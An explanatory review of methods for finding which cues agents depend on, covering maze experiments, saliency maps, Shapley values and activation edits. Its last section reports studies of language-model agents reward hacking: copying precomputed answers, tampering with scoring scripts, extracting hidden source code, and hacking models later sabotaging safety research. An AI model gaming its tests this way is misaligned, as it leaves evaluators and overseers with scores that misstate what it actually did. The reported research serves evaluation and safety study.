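An evaluator who changes one cue at a time can miss that an agent relies on a cue if the agent can use another in its place. In a hypothetical T-shaped maze, a lamp shines above the end with the reward, and an arrow at the fork points to the same end. Five agents each reach the reward in 95% of ordinary episodes. The table shows the percentage of episodes in which each agent succeeds as the evaluator removes the cues. The last column shows the percentage in which each agent goes to the lamp when the arrow points the other way.

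| What the agent uses | Both cues | Arrow only | Lamp only | Neither | Conflict: goes to the lamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lamp | 95 | 50 | 95 | 50 | 95 |
| The arrow | 95 | 95 | 50 | 50 | 5 |
| The lamp, or the arrow if the lamp is off | 95 | 95 | 95 | 50 | 95 |
| The arrow, or the lamp if there is no arrow | 95 | 95 | 95 | 50 | 5 |
| Either, with a coin toss if they disagree | 95 | 95 | 95 | 50 | 50 |

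Someone who removed the lamp, put it back and then removed the arrow would conclude that the last three agents depend on neither. In fact they are helpless without both. To discover this, the evaluator needs a factorial design, which tests every combination of the cues. Writing S for the success rate, the interaction between the two cues is

$$I = S_{\text{both}} - S_{\text{lamp}} - S_{\text{arrow}} + S_{\text{neither}}$$

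The interaction is zero for the first two agents and −0.45 for the other three, whose cues can replace each other. An agent that needed both cues to choose correctly would have an interaction of +0.45.

The factorial design can't distinguish the last three agents, which have identical results in its four columns. A cue-conflict test can, because it makes the cues point to different actions. But the conflict test alone would not distinguish an agent that uses only the lamp from one that also uses the arrow when the lamp is unavailable, so the evaluator needs both designs.

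Twenty episodes per column, 100 in all, are enough here. An evaluator can count 16 or more out of 20 as a high rate, 4 or fewer as a low rate, and anything between as chance. An agent with a true rate of 95% falls short of 16 about 0.3% of the time, and one that chooses at random lands outside the range of 5 to 15 about 1.2% of the time. The probability of classifying all five columns correctly would be about 97% or better.

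Ten cues that can each be present or absent have 1,024 combinations, which would take 20,480 episodes at 20 episodes each. Removing no more than two cues at a time reduces this to 56 combinations and 1,120 episodes, but would miss an agent that can use any one of three interchangeable cues. An evaluator could instead switch every cue on or off at random in each episode, so that any given three cues are all absent in about one episode out of eight. An evaluator who searches all 120 possible sets of three will probably find a few apparent effects by chance, and should confirm them with new episodes.

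### Rats in a plus-shaped maze

Psychologists were using cue-conflict tests on rats in the 1940s. *Place vs. Response Learning* (Goodman, 2021) describes the dispute behind these tests. Edward Tolman held that a rat in a maze learns where the food is, while followers of Clark Hull held that it learns which movement to make. A rat can learn either in a plus-shaped maze. If it always starts in the north arm and the food is always in the west arm, it can reach the food by heading for that place or by making the same turn every time. Goodman notes that the rat's behaviour in training looks the same either way.

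To find out whether the rat learned a place or a turn, the experimenter runs a probe trial that starts the rat from the opposite arm. The familiar turn now leads away from where the food was. Packard and McGaugh (1996), in *Inactivation of Hippocampus or Caudate-Nucleus with Lidocaine*, gave rats four training trials a day and one probe trial each on Day 8 and Day 16. Shortly before each probe, they injected either salt water or lidocaine into the hippocampus or the caudate nucleus. Lidocaine is an anaesthetic that temporarily silences the part of the brain it reaches.

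| Injection before the probe | Day 8 | Day 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Salt water | place | learned turn |
| Lidocaine in the hippocampus | no preference | learned turn |
| Lidocaine in the caudate nucleus | place | place |

By Day 16 the rats normally made the learned turn, but they went to the place when the caudate nucleus was silenced. They still knew the place, like the maze agent that follows the arrow but can fall back on the lamp. The probe trial alone would not have revealed this, since it only shows which cue the rats follow. On Day 8, silencing the hippocampus left the rats with no preference, presumably because they hadn't yet learned the turn well enough to rely on it.

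Each rat had only one probe trial at a time, and even a rat that chose at random would have been put in one of the two categories, so the results describe groups better than individuals. With a software agent whose training has stopped, an evaluator can repeat the probe hundreds of times without teaching it anything.

The rats' preference changed during training that rewarded both strategies equally. Injections into the brain also affected it. Packard's *Place Versus Response Learning Revisited in the Brain* describes a later experiment in which rats received injections of glutamate, a chemical that brain cells use to signal, after early training sessions. Rats injected in the hippocampus mostly chose the place on both probe days, while rats injected in the caudate nucleus mostly made the learned turn on both.

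*A general model of hippocampal and dorsal striatal learning and decision making* (Geerts, Chersi and colleagues, 2020) describes a reinforcement-learning program that reproduced the switch. One part of the program learns which places lead to which, and another learns the value of each movement relative to landmarks. The program gives more weight to whichever part has recently predicted better, with a bias towards the second because it needs less computation. As the second part's errors shrank, the program came to rely mainly on that part. The researchers built both strategies into the program, so the result isn't evidence that an ordinary network would switch in the same way. But it is a reason to repeat dependency tests after further training, even if the return hasn't changed.

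### Pushing an agent to the other wall

The agent without memory created its own cue by walking along a wall as a reminder, so the evaluator could not set that cue at the start of the episode. Déletang and colleagues therefore waited until the agent had taken three steps, then decided at random whether to push it to the opposite wall. Each agent could see only one tile around its body, so the floor tile that indicated the reward's side was out of view once the agent had moved on. They ran 1,000 episodes for each case.

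Before any push, both agents were on the correct side of the corridor at least 98% of the time, although only one needed to be, so watching where they walked would not have been enough to tell which input each one used. The push made the original tile and the agent's position indicate different ends, as in a cue-conflict test.

The size of the drop is also strong evidence that the agent without memory was following its position. If the push had merely confused it, it should have reached the correct end about half the time. Its rates were 10.7% and 0.4%, so it nearly always went to the end on the side where it had been pushed. The other agent's return to the correct end is equally informative, because nothing it could see after the push indicated which end that was.

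### Rearranging an agent's past

An agent that keeps a log of what it has tried also uses that log as an input. *ReplayLens* changes one relationship in the log at a time and has the agent choose again. The evaluator can swap the scores between actions, move intact records to new positions, or rename the actions in both the log and the menu of choices. If the order of the records carries no information, only the first change should affect which action the agent chooses. A fourth change moves the action names but leaves the scores in place, which alters both the score paired with each action and the action's position in the log.

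In the earlier comparison of two networks that made the same choices, moving intact records changed 54% to 80% of the sequential network's decisions, depending on the training run, and none of the summing network's. In the same test on GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, moving records and renaming actions had no effect on its choices (corrected disagreement of 0.000), while swapping the scores changed them (0.807). Its choices always matched the rule of picking the action with the highest average past score.

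Renaming the actions had an effect only when the experimenters hid the scores. The corrected disagreement was then 0.125 with readable names and about zero with meaningless labels. Without the scores, the model may have relied partly on what the names suggested.

A designer would want an agent to depend on the scores, but this dependence can worsen its results if the log is wrong. In another experiment, Astra read eight past results, ran three new trials and then submitted a final design. With correct past scores, it achieved 0.618, slightly above the 0.610 of a random search. With swapped scores, it achieved only 0.359, well below the 0.443 that random search achieved from the same faulty log. In a code-repair task, swapping the scores changed the agent's first choice in 60% of runs but its final submission in only 17%. An evaluator who recorded only first choices would therefore conclude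 that the log mattered much more than one who recorded only final submissions.

In one case, the audit detected that the memory that dropped the oldest arrivals was sensitive to order, but choosing a memory by ordinary scores led to the same replacement as choosing by the audit.

### What the tests can miss

An evaluator can vary only the cues they have listed. Déletang and colleagues point out that it can be much easier to discover that an agent doesn't follow the pill than to identify the floor as the cue it does follow. So it makes sense to move the intended cue first. If the agent doesn't follow it, something else must be guiding the choice, even if the evaluator hasn't thought of it. An agent that passes this test may still use an unlisted cue in some settings.

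Some combinations can't exist. In the plus-maze, the starting arm and the turn determine which arm the rat enters, so an experimenter can't set all three independently. Other combinations can be fed into a network but could never occur in use, such as a speed reading of zero while the scenery moves past. If the agent fails on one of these, it may have a dependency that would never cause harm, or it may just be responding arbitrarily to a strange input. Strangeness alone is a less likely explanation if the agent copes with control changes of a similar size.

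A finding that an agent doesn't use an input depends on how many situations the evaluator tries. *ReplayLens* includes a blind trial on artificial memories with known rules. The audit correctly identified every memory that ignored order but missed one that depended on it. Reordering had changed what this memory stored, but too few decisions changed to cross the detection threshold.

Publishing a test also lets developers train agents on its examples or select agents by their results. In the invented maze, an agent that turns at random has a 0.6% chance of reaching the correct end in at least 16 of 20 episodes. A developer who tried 100 such agents would have about a 45% chance of finding one that passed. Testing that agent on new episodes would show that it turns at random. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) recommends replacing fixed test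 sets with ones that a program generates afresh, using settings the evaluator can vary.

### What to report

Rabanser and colleagues also propose twelve measures to report besides average success. They cover consistency across repeated runs, robustness to changed conditions, the accuracy of an agent's stated confidence, and how often and how badly it breaks rules. Their measure of consistent outcomes is

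$$C = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{t=1}^{M}(2\hat{p}_t - 1)^2$$

where M is the number of tasks and p̂ₜ is the share of runs in which the agent completes task t. An agent that always completes half the tasks and never completes the others scores 1. One that has an even chance on every task also has a 50% success rate, but its consistency approaches 0 as the number of runs grows. With the five runs per task that the researchers used, it would still average 0.2, because chance makes p̂ₜ vary around one half.

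In tests of 15 language models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, overall reliability improved only slightly. Most models performed well with faulty tools, but rewording the instructions still affected many of them. The robustness measure divides the success rate under changed conditions by the success rate under ordinary conditions and caps the result at 1. Because it compares averages, an agent still scores 1 if the changes make it fail ten tasks it used to complete and complete ten it used to fail.

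An agent that ignores its instructions altogether can also pass a test of rewording. OpenVLA-OFT came close to ignoring them on LIBERO's Object tasks, where removing the instruction hardly affected its success. An agent can therefore be highly reliable while depending on the wrong inputs, and Rabanser and colleagues warn that a consistent, robust agent may still pursue goals its user doesn't want. Evaluators also need a second test, in which the instruction asks for something else and the agent's behaviour ought to change.

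*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) tests such agents with a factorial design that crosses three levels of altered wording with two levels of tool faults on 20 tasks. The full study, with repeated runs, two models, two agent designs and a separate test of fault types, took 1,280 episodes. One model's success rate fell from 96.9% to 88.1% at the strongest level of altered wording. That level mixes paraphrases, irrelevant details and corrections, so an evaluator can't attribute the drop to any one of them. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) recommends measuring the whole course of a task and, for agents that act on their surroundings or keep a memory, how well they recover from failures.

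The report should list the dependencies of each training seed in a separate row. If ten agents average 50% in the lamp-and-arrow conflict test, five may follow the lamp and five the arrow, or all ten may choose at random. Each row should give the agent's score and the number of episodes for every intervention, how the agent's actions changed, and when in training the evaluator tested it. The report should also list untested cues and combinations of cues. A buyer whose building has unreliable lamps could then check whether the agent was tested in a maze with the lamp off.

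## Do saliency maps and network internals give the right answer?

An evaluator who changes one cue at a time needs a list of cues. Saliency maps seem to avoid this requirement, because they highlight parts of the input without anyone naming a cue. Researchers have also searched inside trained networks for the features that drive their choices. Both approaches have exposed shortcuts, but people can easily read more into the results than the measurements support.

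### Blurring the screen one patch at a time

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, make a map by blurring a small patch of the screen and measuring how much the network's output changes. Write I for the current frame and Ĩ for a blurred copy of it. M is a grid of weights between 0 and 1, highest at a chosen point (i, j) and fading over roughly five pixels. The altered frame is

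$$\Phi(I,i,j) = I \odot (1 - M) + \tilde{I} \odot M$$

where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The altered frame is blurry near the chosen point and matches the original elsewhere. The saliency of the point is

$$S(i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert u(I) - u(\Phi(I,i,j)) \rVert^2$$

Here u is the list of scores, one per action, that the network converts into probabilities. The squared double bars mean the sum of the squared differences between the two lists. The researchers repeat this for one point in every 5 × 5 patch, which takes 256 altered copies of an 80 × 80 frame. They then overlay the results on the game picture in colour.

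A blur is an intervention, so a saliency map is closer to a test of dependency than a correlation would be. But S measures changes in the scores of actions, not in the actions themselves. If blurring a patch raised the scores of all three possible actions by 2, S would be 6, but the action probabilities would stay the same, so the blur would have revealed no dependency by our definition. An agent may also respond to blurring an object but not to moving it, or vice versa.

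### A shortcut that the experimenters planted

Greydanus and colleagues built a shortcut into Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders to test whether saliency maps could expose it. They added "hint pixels" to the top of each frame, whose brightness encoded the action an expert agent would most probably take. New agents learned to predict the expert's policy from these frames. Control agents were trained the same way but with random hint pixels, so they had to use the game itself.

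After three million frames of training, all the agents' average scores were at or above human baselines. The researchers could not tell the agents that relied on the hints from the controls by watching them play, but the saliency maps clearly showed the difference in all three games.

The researchers also showed 31 students videos of one agent of each kind playing Breakout, first without saliency maps and then with them. Without the maps, 35.5% picked the control agent as having the more robust strategy, and 48.4% picked the agent that used the hints. With the maps, 58.1% picked the control agent and 25.8% picked the other. Because everyone saw the maps second, watching the same play again could account for some of the change. But students generally cited the hint pixels as their reason for switching, which suggests that the maps themselves helped.

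Greydanus and colleagues already knew which regions were important, and they describe the result as confirming that their method finds them. The hint pixels were also an easy target because nothing else appeared in that part of the screen, yet about a third of the students did not name them as the agent's main source of information after seeing the maps. A saliency map also can't separate two cues in the same pixels, such as a ball's colour and its position.

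### What the maps show in Pong

The shortcut in Pong is harder to spot. PPO agents' maps highlight the ball and both paddles, but hiding the opponent or holding it still ruins most agents' play. Delfosse and colleagues warn that such a map leads people to think the agent attends to all the relevant objects, and argue that only altering the environment can expose the shortcut.

The map may still be accurate as a measurement, because blurring the ball could well change the network's scores. But it doesn't show whether the agent uses the ball to decide where to put its paddle.

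For the Pong agent that Greydanus and colleagues studied, the saliency map instead highlighted almost nothing except the agent's own paddle as the ball approached. The agent won over 95% of its games, often with a shot that the opponent could not return. The researchers concluded that it was exploiting the predictable movements of the ball and opponent, and had overfitted to that opponent.

That may be right, but this agent had a memory and the method blurs only the current frame, so the network could have carried the ball's position and speed over from earlier frames. A dark patch at the ball therefore doesn't show that the agent was ignoring it. High saliency also need not mean that an object matters to the return. Once the agent had hit its winning shot, the map centred entirely on the ball, even though neither paddle could then affect the outcome.

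### Testing the stories that people read into maps

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, collected 46 claims about agents from 11 papers that used saliency maps as evidence. Only three of the claims had any further experimental support, and in one case that support was more saliency maps from additional runs of the game.

The researchers then tested three explanations of their own in rewritten Atari games whose state they could change directly. They used three kinds of saliency map, including the blurring method.

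A tunnel through the wall of bricks was bright on a Breakout agent's saliency map, and the first explanation was that the agent had learned to aim at it. If so, the tunnel should stay bright when the whole wall moves sideways. But it became dimmer when the bricks moved left and brighter when they moved right. Moving the ball and paddle as well did not restore the original pattern, so the brightness had depended on the tunnel's location.

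The other two stories came from Amidar, a game in which the agent walks along passages and avoids enemies. Enemies seemed brighter on the saliency map when they were close, which suggested that the agent was watching for nearby danger. During ordinary play, distance and brightness were modestly correlated for one of the five enemies (r = −0.28). When the researchers moved that enemy nearer or further away, the correlation almost disappeared (−0.03), and it was negligible for the other four too.

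The displayed score was also bright on the saliency map, so perhaps the agent was using it to guide its route. The researchers froze the score, counted it down, reset it every few steps or replaced it with random numbers. These edits reduced the agent's reward by different amounts, mostly because the agent died sooner. But the score's brightness stayed much the same, and changes in brightness were only weakly related to changes in reward.

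None of the three stories was fully supported, but the maps were partly right about the score. The agent's play did depend on the score, which has no effect on the game, and the map had highlighted it. The evidence for that dependency came from editing the score, since the map couldn't show which edits would harm the agent's play.

The tests of the tunnel and the enemies are weaker evidence about the agents themselves. They measured whether the map changed as expected, not whether the agent stopped aiming at tunnels or avoiding enemies. For example, an agent might aim only at tunnels on the right. Atrey and colleagues recommend using maps to generate hypotheses, then testing those by experiment. Greydanus and colleagues did this when Ms. Pac-Man agents kept running into ghosts. The maps showed that the agents were not tracking the ghosts, so the researchers checked the rewards and found that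 the agents received no penalty for being caught.

### Sharing credit between features

Blurring one patch at a time can also miss cues that can replace each other, like the lamp and the arrow in the invented maze. Shapley values deal with this by considering every combination of features. The method comes from game theory, where it divides a payoff fairly among players who earned it together. Reveal the features one at a time and credit each with the change it brings. A feature's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. For two features x and y,

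$$\phi_x = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[v(x) - v(\text{none})] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,[v(x,y) - v(y)]$$

where v is the quantity to explain when the agent knows only the features in the brackets.

Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, apply this separately to the probability of an action and to the expected return. In their example, a car follows road signs that each show an arrow and a distance. The first sign points right and shows 10 miles, and the second points left and shows 2. The car loses 1 point for each turn and earns 10 for arriving. At the first junction, both directions lead to the goal, and the routes are equally long. At the second, a wrong turn ends the trip without the 10 points.

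One comparison uses two cars that act identically when they can see the whole sign. The first uses only the arrow and turns at random without it. The second can use either the arrow or the distance. The table shows the credit given to each feature.

| Car | Turning right at the first junction | Return from the first junction | Return from the second junction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only the arrow | arrow 0.5, distance 0 | arrow 0, distance 0 | arrow 5, distance 0 |
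| Can use either | arrow 0.25, distance 0.25 | arrow 0, distance 0 | arrow 2.5, distance 2.5 |

At the second junction, the first car scores 9 with the arrow. Without it, the car averages 4, because it scores 9 half the time and −1 the other half. The arrow therefore gets all 5 points of credit.

The two cars get different credits because the example specifies what each does when part of the sign is missing. A trained network usually has no such rule, since it needs some value for every input. Beechey and colleagues mainly handle missing features by averaging over the situations the agent actually meets that match the known features. On this trip, a distance of 10 miles occurs only at the first junction, where the car always turns right. Knowing the distance is enough to predict the turn, so the arrow and the distance get 0.25 each, even for a car that never reads the distance.

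The credits for behaviour depend only on what a policy does in the situations it meets, so two policies that act alike there get identical credits. If floor and pill always agree, a perfect pill agent and a perfect floor agent would both have a credit of 0.25 for each cue, and the credits cannot tell them apart any better than the return can.

Another method fills in the missing features independently of the known ones. If the arrow-only car gets the true distance but a random arrow, it turns right half the time. The arrow now gets 0.5 and the distance 0, which matches what the car uses. But this method also tests the policy on signs that never occur, such as a right arrow with 2 miles. This is in effect a cue-conflict test, and the car's response to such a sign may be arbitrary. Beechey and colleagues prefer the first method partly for this reason.

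Beechey and colleagues also warn against confusing what an agent does with what someone can predict about it. In noughts and crosses, an agent that plays perfectly against a perfect opponent always draws. Every position therefore has the same predicted return, and no square gets any credit for the prediction. But when the agent has to block a winning line, the opponent's two marks get the most credit for the actual return, because the agent would lose if it did not respond to them. Several earlier studies calculated Shapley values for a network's predictions of return, and Beechey and colleagues caution against reading such values as explanations of behaviour.

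### Present in the network, but not necessarily used

The numbers a network computes as it processes its input are called activations. Researchers can check whether the activations contain information about a feature by training a probe, a small separate model that predicts the feature from them. A probe might recover the pill's side almost perfectly from the activations of Agent A, which follows the floor. In the ordinary mazes, the probe might be predicting the pill's side from information about the floor. Researchers could rule this out by using mazes in which the floor and pill vary separately, but a successful probe still wouldn't show that the agent relies on the pill.

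Suppose a layer has two activations: f, which is 1 for grass and −1 for sand, and p, which is 1 for a pill on the left and −1 for a pill on the right. If the next layer turns the agent left when f is positive and right when it is negative, a probe can still read the pill's side from p without error. But p has no effect on the turn, so reversing its sign while the network runs would leave every turn the same. Reversing the sign of f would change every turn.

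Editing activations therefore tests whether the network uses a feature, much as moving the pill tests whether the agent's behavior depends on it. Both tests need controls, because an unnatural activation value might disrupt the network for reasons unrelated to the feature. One solution is to copy activations from a real input in which the feature differs, then compare the effect with that of copying from an input in which the feature is the same.

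### Blinding an agent to one kind of hazard

Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, studied a CoinRun agent that failed only about one level in 200. They broke down the network's estimate of its chance of success into contributions from a hidden layer and found patterns that seemed to detect coins, enemies and buzzsaws. To check this, they edited the network's weights, the numbers set by training, so that the agent would no longer respond to one detector. They then ran each version on 10,000 levels, and the table shows the percentage it failed because of each hazard.

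| Version | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Edited to ignore buzzsaws | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Edited to ignore enemies moving left | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original, with buzzsaws made invisible | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The first edit made buzzsaws far more dangerous to the agent without measurably affecting how it handled other hazards. This is good evidence that the agent used the detector to avoid buzzsaws. But the edited agent still did much better than the original agent did when buzzsaws were invisible, so the network must have had other ways to detect them. Someone who removed one detector and saw no effect could therefore wrongly conclude that an agent doesn't use the feature it detects.

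A network can use a coin to predict success without using it to decide where to go. Hilton and colleagues found that the network they studied used coins to estimate its chance of success. Yet in the goal misgeneralization experiment, CoinRun agents generally ignored the coin once it was no longer at the end of the level.

Hilton and colleagues also compared agents trained on different numbers of levels. Two agents trained on only 100 levels completed 99.96% and 99.97% of them, but only 62% and 64% of new levels. Two trained on 100,000 levels completed slightly fewer of their training levels, 99.57% and 99.37%, but over 99% of new ones. The features the researchers found after training on 100 levels responded to irrelevant background objects. The network's estimate of success also rose smoothly during a level, which suggests it had memorised how many steps were left.

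Two researchers judged what share of these features they could interpret, without being told how many levels each agent had trained on. For one of the 100-level agents, one researcher put the share at 52.5% and the other at 8.75%. For the agents trained on 100,000 levels, the figures ranged from 70% to 96%. The method was therefore least reliable for the agents that had learned a shortcut, which are the ones an evaluator most needs to identify.

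### Moving the cheese inside the network

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied the simulated mouse that sometimes heads for the top-right corner instead of the cheese. In about 5,000 mazes where the two routes diverge, they could predict the mouse's choice from three distances in each maze with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing the cheese. The straight-line distance to the cheese helped predict the choice even after they accounted for the number of steps along the path.

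Researchers inspected 128 channels about halfway through the network, each a grid of activations that roughly corresponds to the layout of the maze. In 11 channels, the active spot moved with the cheese. They then replaced these channels' activations with those from other mazes and checked the mouse's most probable action at the square where the routes diverge. The action changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

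The difference shows that the network uses the cheese's location as represented in these channels. The 11% suggests that the channels also carry something else that affects the mouse. Cheese in a new place may still lie in the same direction from the decision square, so the mouse didn't necessarily ignore the cheese in the other 60% of cases.

The researchers could also steer the mouse by setting one of 32,768 activations to a high value. The mouse often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese, though this didn't work for some locations. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better, and moving the real cheese worked better still. The network must therefore also track the cheese in ways the researchers hadn't found.

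Another edit subtracted the difference between the activations with and without cheese, which made the mouse much less likely to head for the cheese. Adding the same difference had no effect. Mini and colleagues describe the network as pursuing several goals, depending on the maze. The edits are more direct evidence of how the network represents the cheese's location than of its goals, because the subtraction may simply stop the network from detecting the cheese.

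*How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* extends this approach to a game in which an agent collects coloured keys in a fixed order. It calls replication in other environments and network designs the most critical next step. In 2026, Zhang and colleagues applied similar reasoning to π0.5, a much larger network, and they too found only part of the cause.

### What each method could establish about the maze agents

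The T-shaped maze is a simple case for comparing these methods. Suppose an evaluator has one agent that always follows the pill and another that always follows the floor, but has recordings only of mazes where the two cues agree.

| Method | Can it separate the two agents? | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | Possibly, if blurring the floor affects one network more than the other | Whether swapping the floor or the pill would change the turn |
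| Shapley values based on situations the agent meets | No, both cues get equal credit in both agents | Which cue each agent uses |
| Shapley values with missing features filled in independently | Yes, by running the agents on combinations absent from the recordings | Whether a response to an unfamiliar maze reflects ordinary behaviour |
| Probe | No, if both networks contain both cues | Whether either network uses what the probe finds |
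| Edited activations | Yes, if the evaluator can find and change one cue's representation without changing the other's | Whether the network also uses the cue in ways the edit missed |

Finding separate representations of floor and pill would be hard with these recordings alone, because any activation that tracks one cue also tracks the other. If the evaluator can build new mazes, a cue-conflict test is enough to settle the question. Editing activations is more useful when changing the input can't isolate the cause, as with the robot arm, where any change to the instruction affects both the direct route and the one through the image.

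## Do language-model agents reach equal task scores by different means?

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses an action, such as running a command or editing a file, and reads the result before choosing the next one. Evaluators usually score the agent once, at the end, by checking whether its code passes a set of tests, whether it completed the task, or whether a human or model grader approves of the answer. If success counts as 1 and failure as 0, the agent's undiscounted expected return is its success rate. Two agents with the same success rate can therefore differ in all the ways that two agents with the same return can.

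These agents also have a kind of cue that the maze agents lacked. The tests are often in files that the agent can read, so it can base its actions on how its work will be scored. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent gets a high score by exploiting weaknesses in the scoring instead of doing the task as intended.

### Two ways to fix a bug

*Position: Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests* (Cherep, Singh and Maes, 2026) gives a stylized example, not an experiment, in which two agents are asked to fix a bug and succeed if the code passes the tests. Agent A writes the expected answers for the failing test cases into the code. Agent B works out what kind of mistake causes the failures and repairs the algorithm. If the code were a calendar that mishandles leap years, and 2024 were the only leap year in the tests, Agent A might add a special rule for 2024. Both agents' calendars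 would pass the tests, but A's would be wrong in 2028.

In the paper's terms, passing the tests does not identify an agent's strategy, because agents with different strategies can pass. Cherep and colleagues suggest telling the two debugging agents apart by features of their edits, such as size. Running the code on another leap year would be a more direct check, because a short edit can be a hack or a good repair.

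Anyone who reads the two calendars can see which agent took the shortcut. That isn't always possible when the task is to produce an answer, because a copied answer can be identical to one an agent worked out.

### Similar success with and without exploits

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measured both whether agents got the correct result and how they got it. The agents had to clean data, search logs, speed up programs or reconstruct damaged datasets, sometimes in chains of up to seven steps. A grader outside the agent's workspace recomputed the correct result to decide whether a run succeeded. A separate set of rules searched the log of commands and file accesses for exploits, such as tampering with a scoring script or inventing the output of a skipped step, so a run could count as both a success and an exploit.

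In one task, the agent had to search a 50-megabyte log for certain identifiers, which takes about eight commands or other tool calls. In one run, OpenAI's model o3 listed the folder's files, found one with precomputed identifiers that the instructions did not mention, and copied them in two calls. When o3 could not access that file, it still solved the task, and did so honestly.

Thaman tested 13 models released in 2024 and 2025. The table gives percentages for seven of them. The harder tasks offered the same opportunities to cheat but took more work to complete honestly.

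| Model | Success | Runs with an exploit | Runs with an exploit, harder tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| o3 | 87.9 | 11.8 | 19.6 |
| o1 | 86.7 | 6.8 | 12.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2 | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 82.0 | 0.6 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2 | 13.9 | 22.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8 | 0.6 | 3.9 |

Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 are 0.6 points apart in success, which could easily be chance. Their exploit rates are clearly different. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 goes no higher than 1.3%, and the one for o3 goes no lower than 4.2%. (The exploit rate includes runs that failed, so subtracting it from the success rate doesn't give the rate of honest success.)

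Thaman then closed many of the loopholes, for example by hiding files that the agent did not need and by checking intermediate steps. Exploits fell from 6.5% of runs to 0.8%, while success fell only from 83.2% to 82.8%, so someone who recorded only success would have seen almost no difference. Perhaps the agents mostly did the work honestly once the shortcut was gone, as o3 did in the log search. Many of the exploits may also not have led to success in the first place.

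On the harder tasks, a successful honest solution took a median of 23 tool calls instead of 12, and the exploit rate rose for all 13 models. The increases for the two Claude 4.5 models are each too small to rule out chance. But the pattern across models suggests that whether an agent uses an exploit depends partly on how much work the honest solution takes, so not using exploits on easy tasks is weak evidence that an agent won't use them on hard ones.

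Training seems to matter too. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share their design and pretraining, but R1-Zero's later training relied on reinforcement learning. R1-Zero's exploit rate was much higher than V3's in all four families of tasks. Because all of their later training differed, the comparison can't isolate reinforcement learning as the cause.

The smallest rates need some caution because several rates for single families of tasks are above zero but below 1%, while a single exploit should amount to over 1% of a model's runs in a family at the sample sizes Thaman gives. The large gap between o3 and the Claude 4.5 models doesn't depend on such small differences. Thaman also checked 50 flagged and 50 unflagged runs by hand and found three false alarms and no missed exploits.

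### One model, three time horizons

Thaman could report success and exploits separately. When an evaluator has to combine them into one number, that number can depend almost entirely on how the evaluator counts cheating. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had this problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

METR measures models by their 50% time horizon, an estimate of how long a person would take to do a task that the model has an even chance of completing. As eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out, this is different from how long the model can keep running. A model with a two-hour horizon might finish such a task in minutes.

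In its June evaluation, METR (2026) defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task rules out. In one case, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than it had for any public model tested with the same agent program. It calculated the horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated horizon | 95% interval |
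|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | – |

A made-up example illustrates why the estimates differ so much. Suppose a model attempts a long task ten times, with three honest successes, five cheating attempts and two honest failures. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if the evaluator discards the cheating attempts, and 80% if cheating counts as success. The task is within the model's horizon under the last two rules but not the first.

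METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure gives the same score to a model that could have solved the task honestly and one that could not. Counting it as success gives credit for finding a loophole, and puts the estimate far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Discarding the cheating attempts leaves no data for several of the long tasks that would be most informative. The upper end of that interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. All three figures also depend on how much of the cheating METR detected, and METR believes the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. METR used other benchmark scores and the general trend to judge that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

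Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that Sol's horizon, measured by the usual method, is roughly level with that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Someone who compared only those two horizons would not learn how unusual Sol's cheating was.

### A training prompt that limited the spread of misbehaviour

Models can also hack equally often in training and behave differently afterwards. In a 2025 Anthropic study, MacDiarmid and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models on coding tasks whose scoring could be exploited. Models that learned to hack the scoring also began to misbehave elsewhere, for example by sabotaging safety research. When the researchers added a training prompt that described reward hacking as acceptable, a method called inoculation prompting, the models still learned to hack, but the misbehaviour did not spread in the same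 way.

*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reproduced the effect with the openly available Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, using 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests. A model could pass by ending the program before the tests ran or by returning the answers the tests expected. By the end of training, the models that learned to hack did so about 100% of the time. Each model's misbehaviour score was the average of ten measures, including whether it would frame a colleague for breaking financial rules, with higher scores being worse. Across five training runs without the added prompt, the hacking models scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Hacking models trained with the prompt scored about the same as models that had never learned to hack. The result may not generalise, since a team at the UK AI Security Institute found no measurable benefit in the models it tested.

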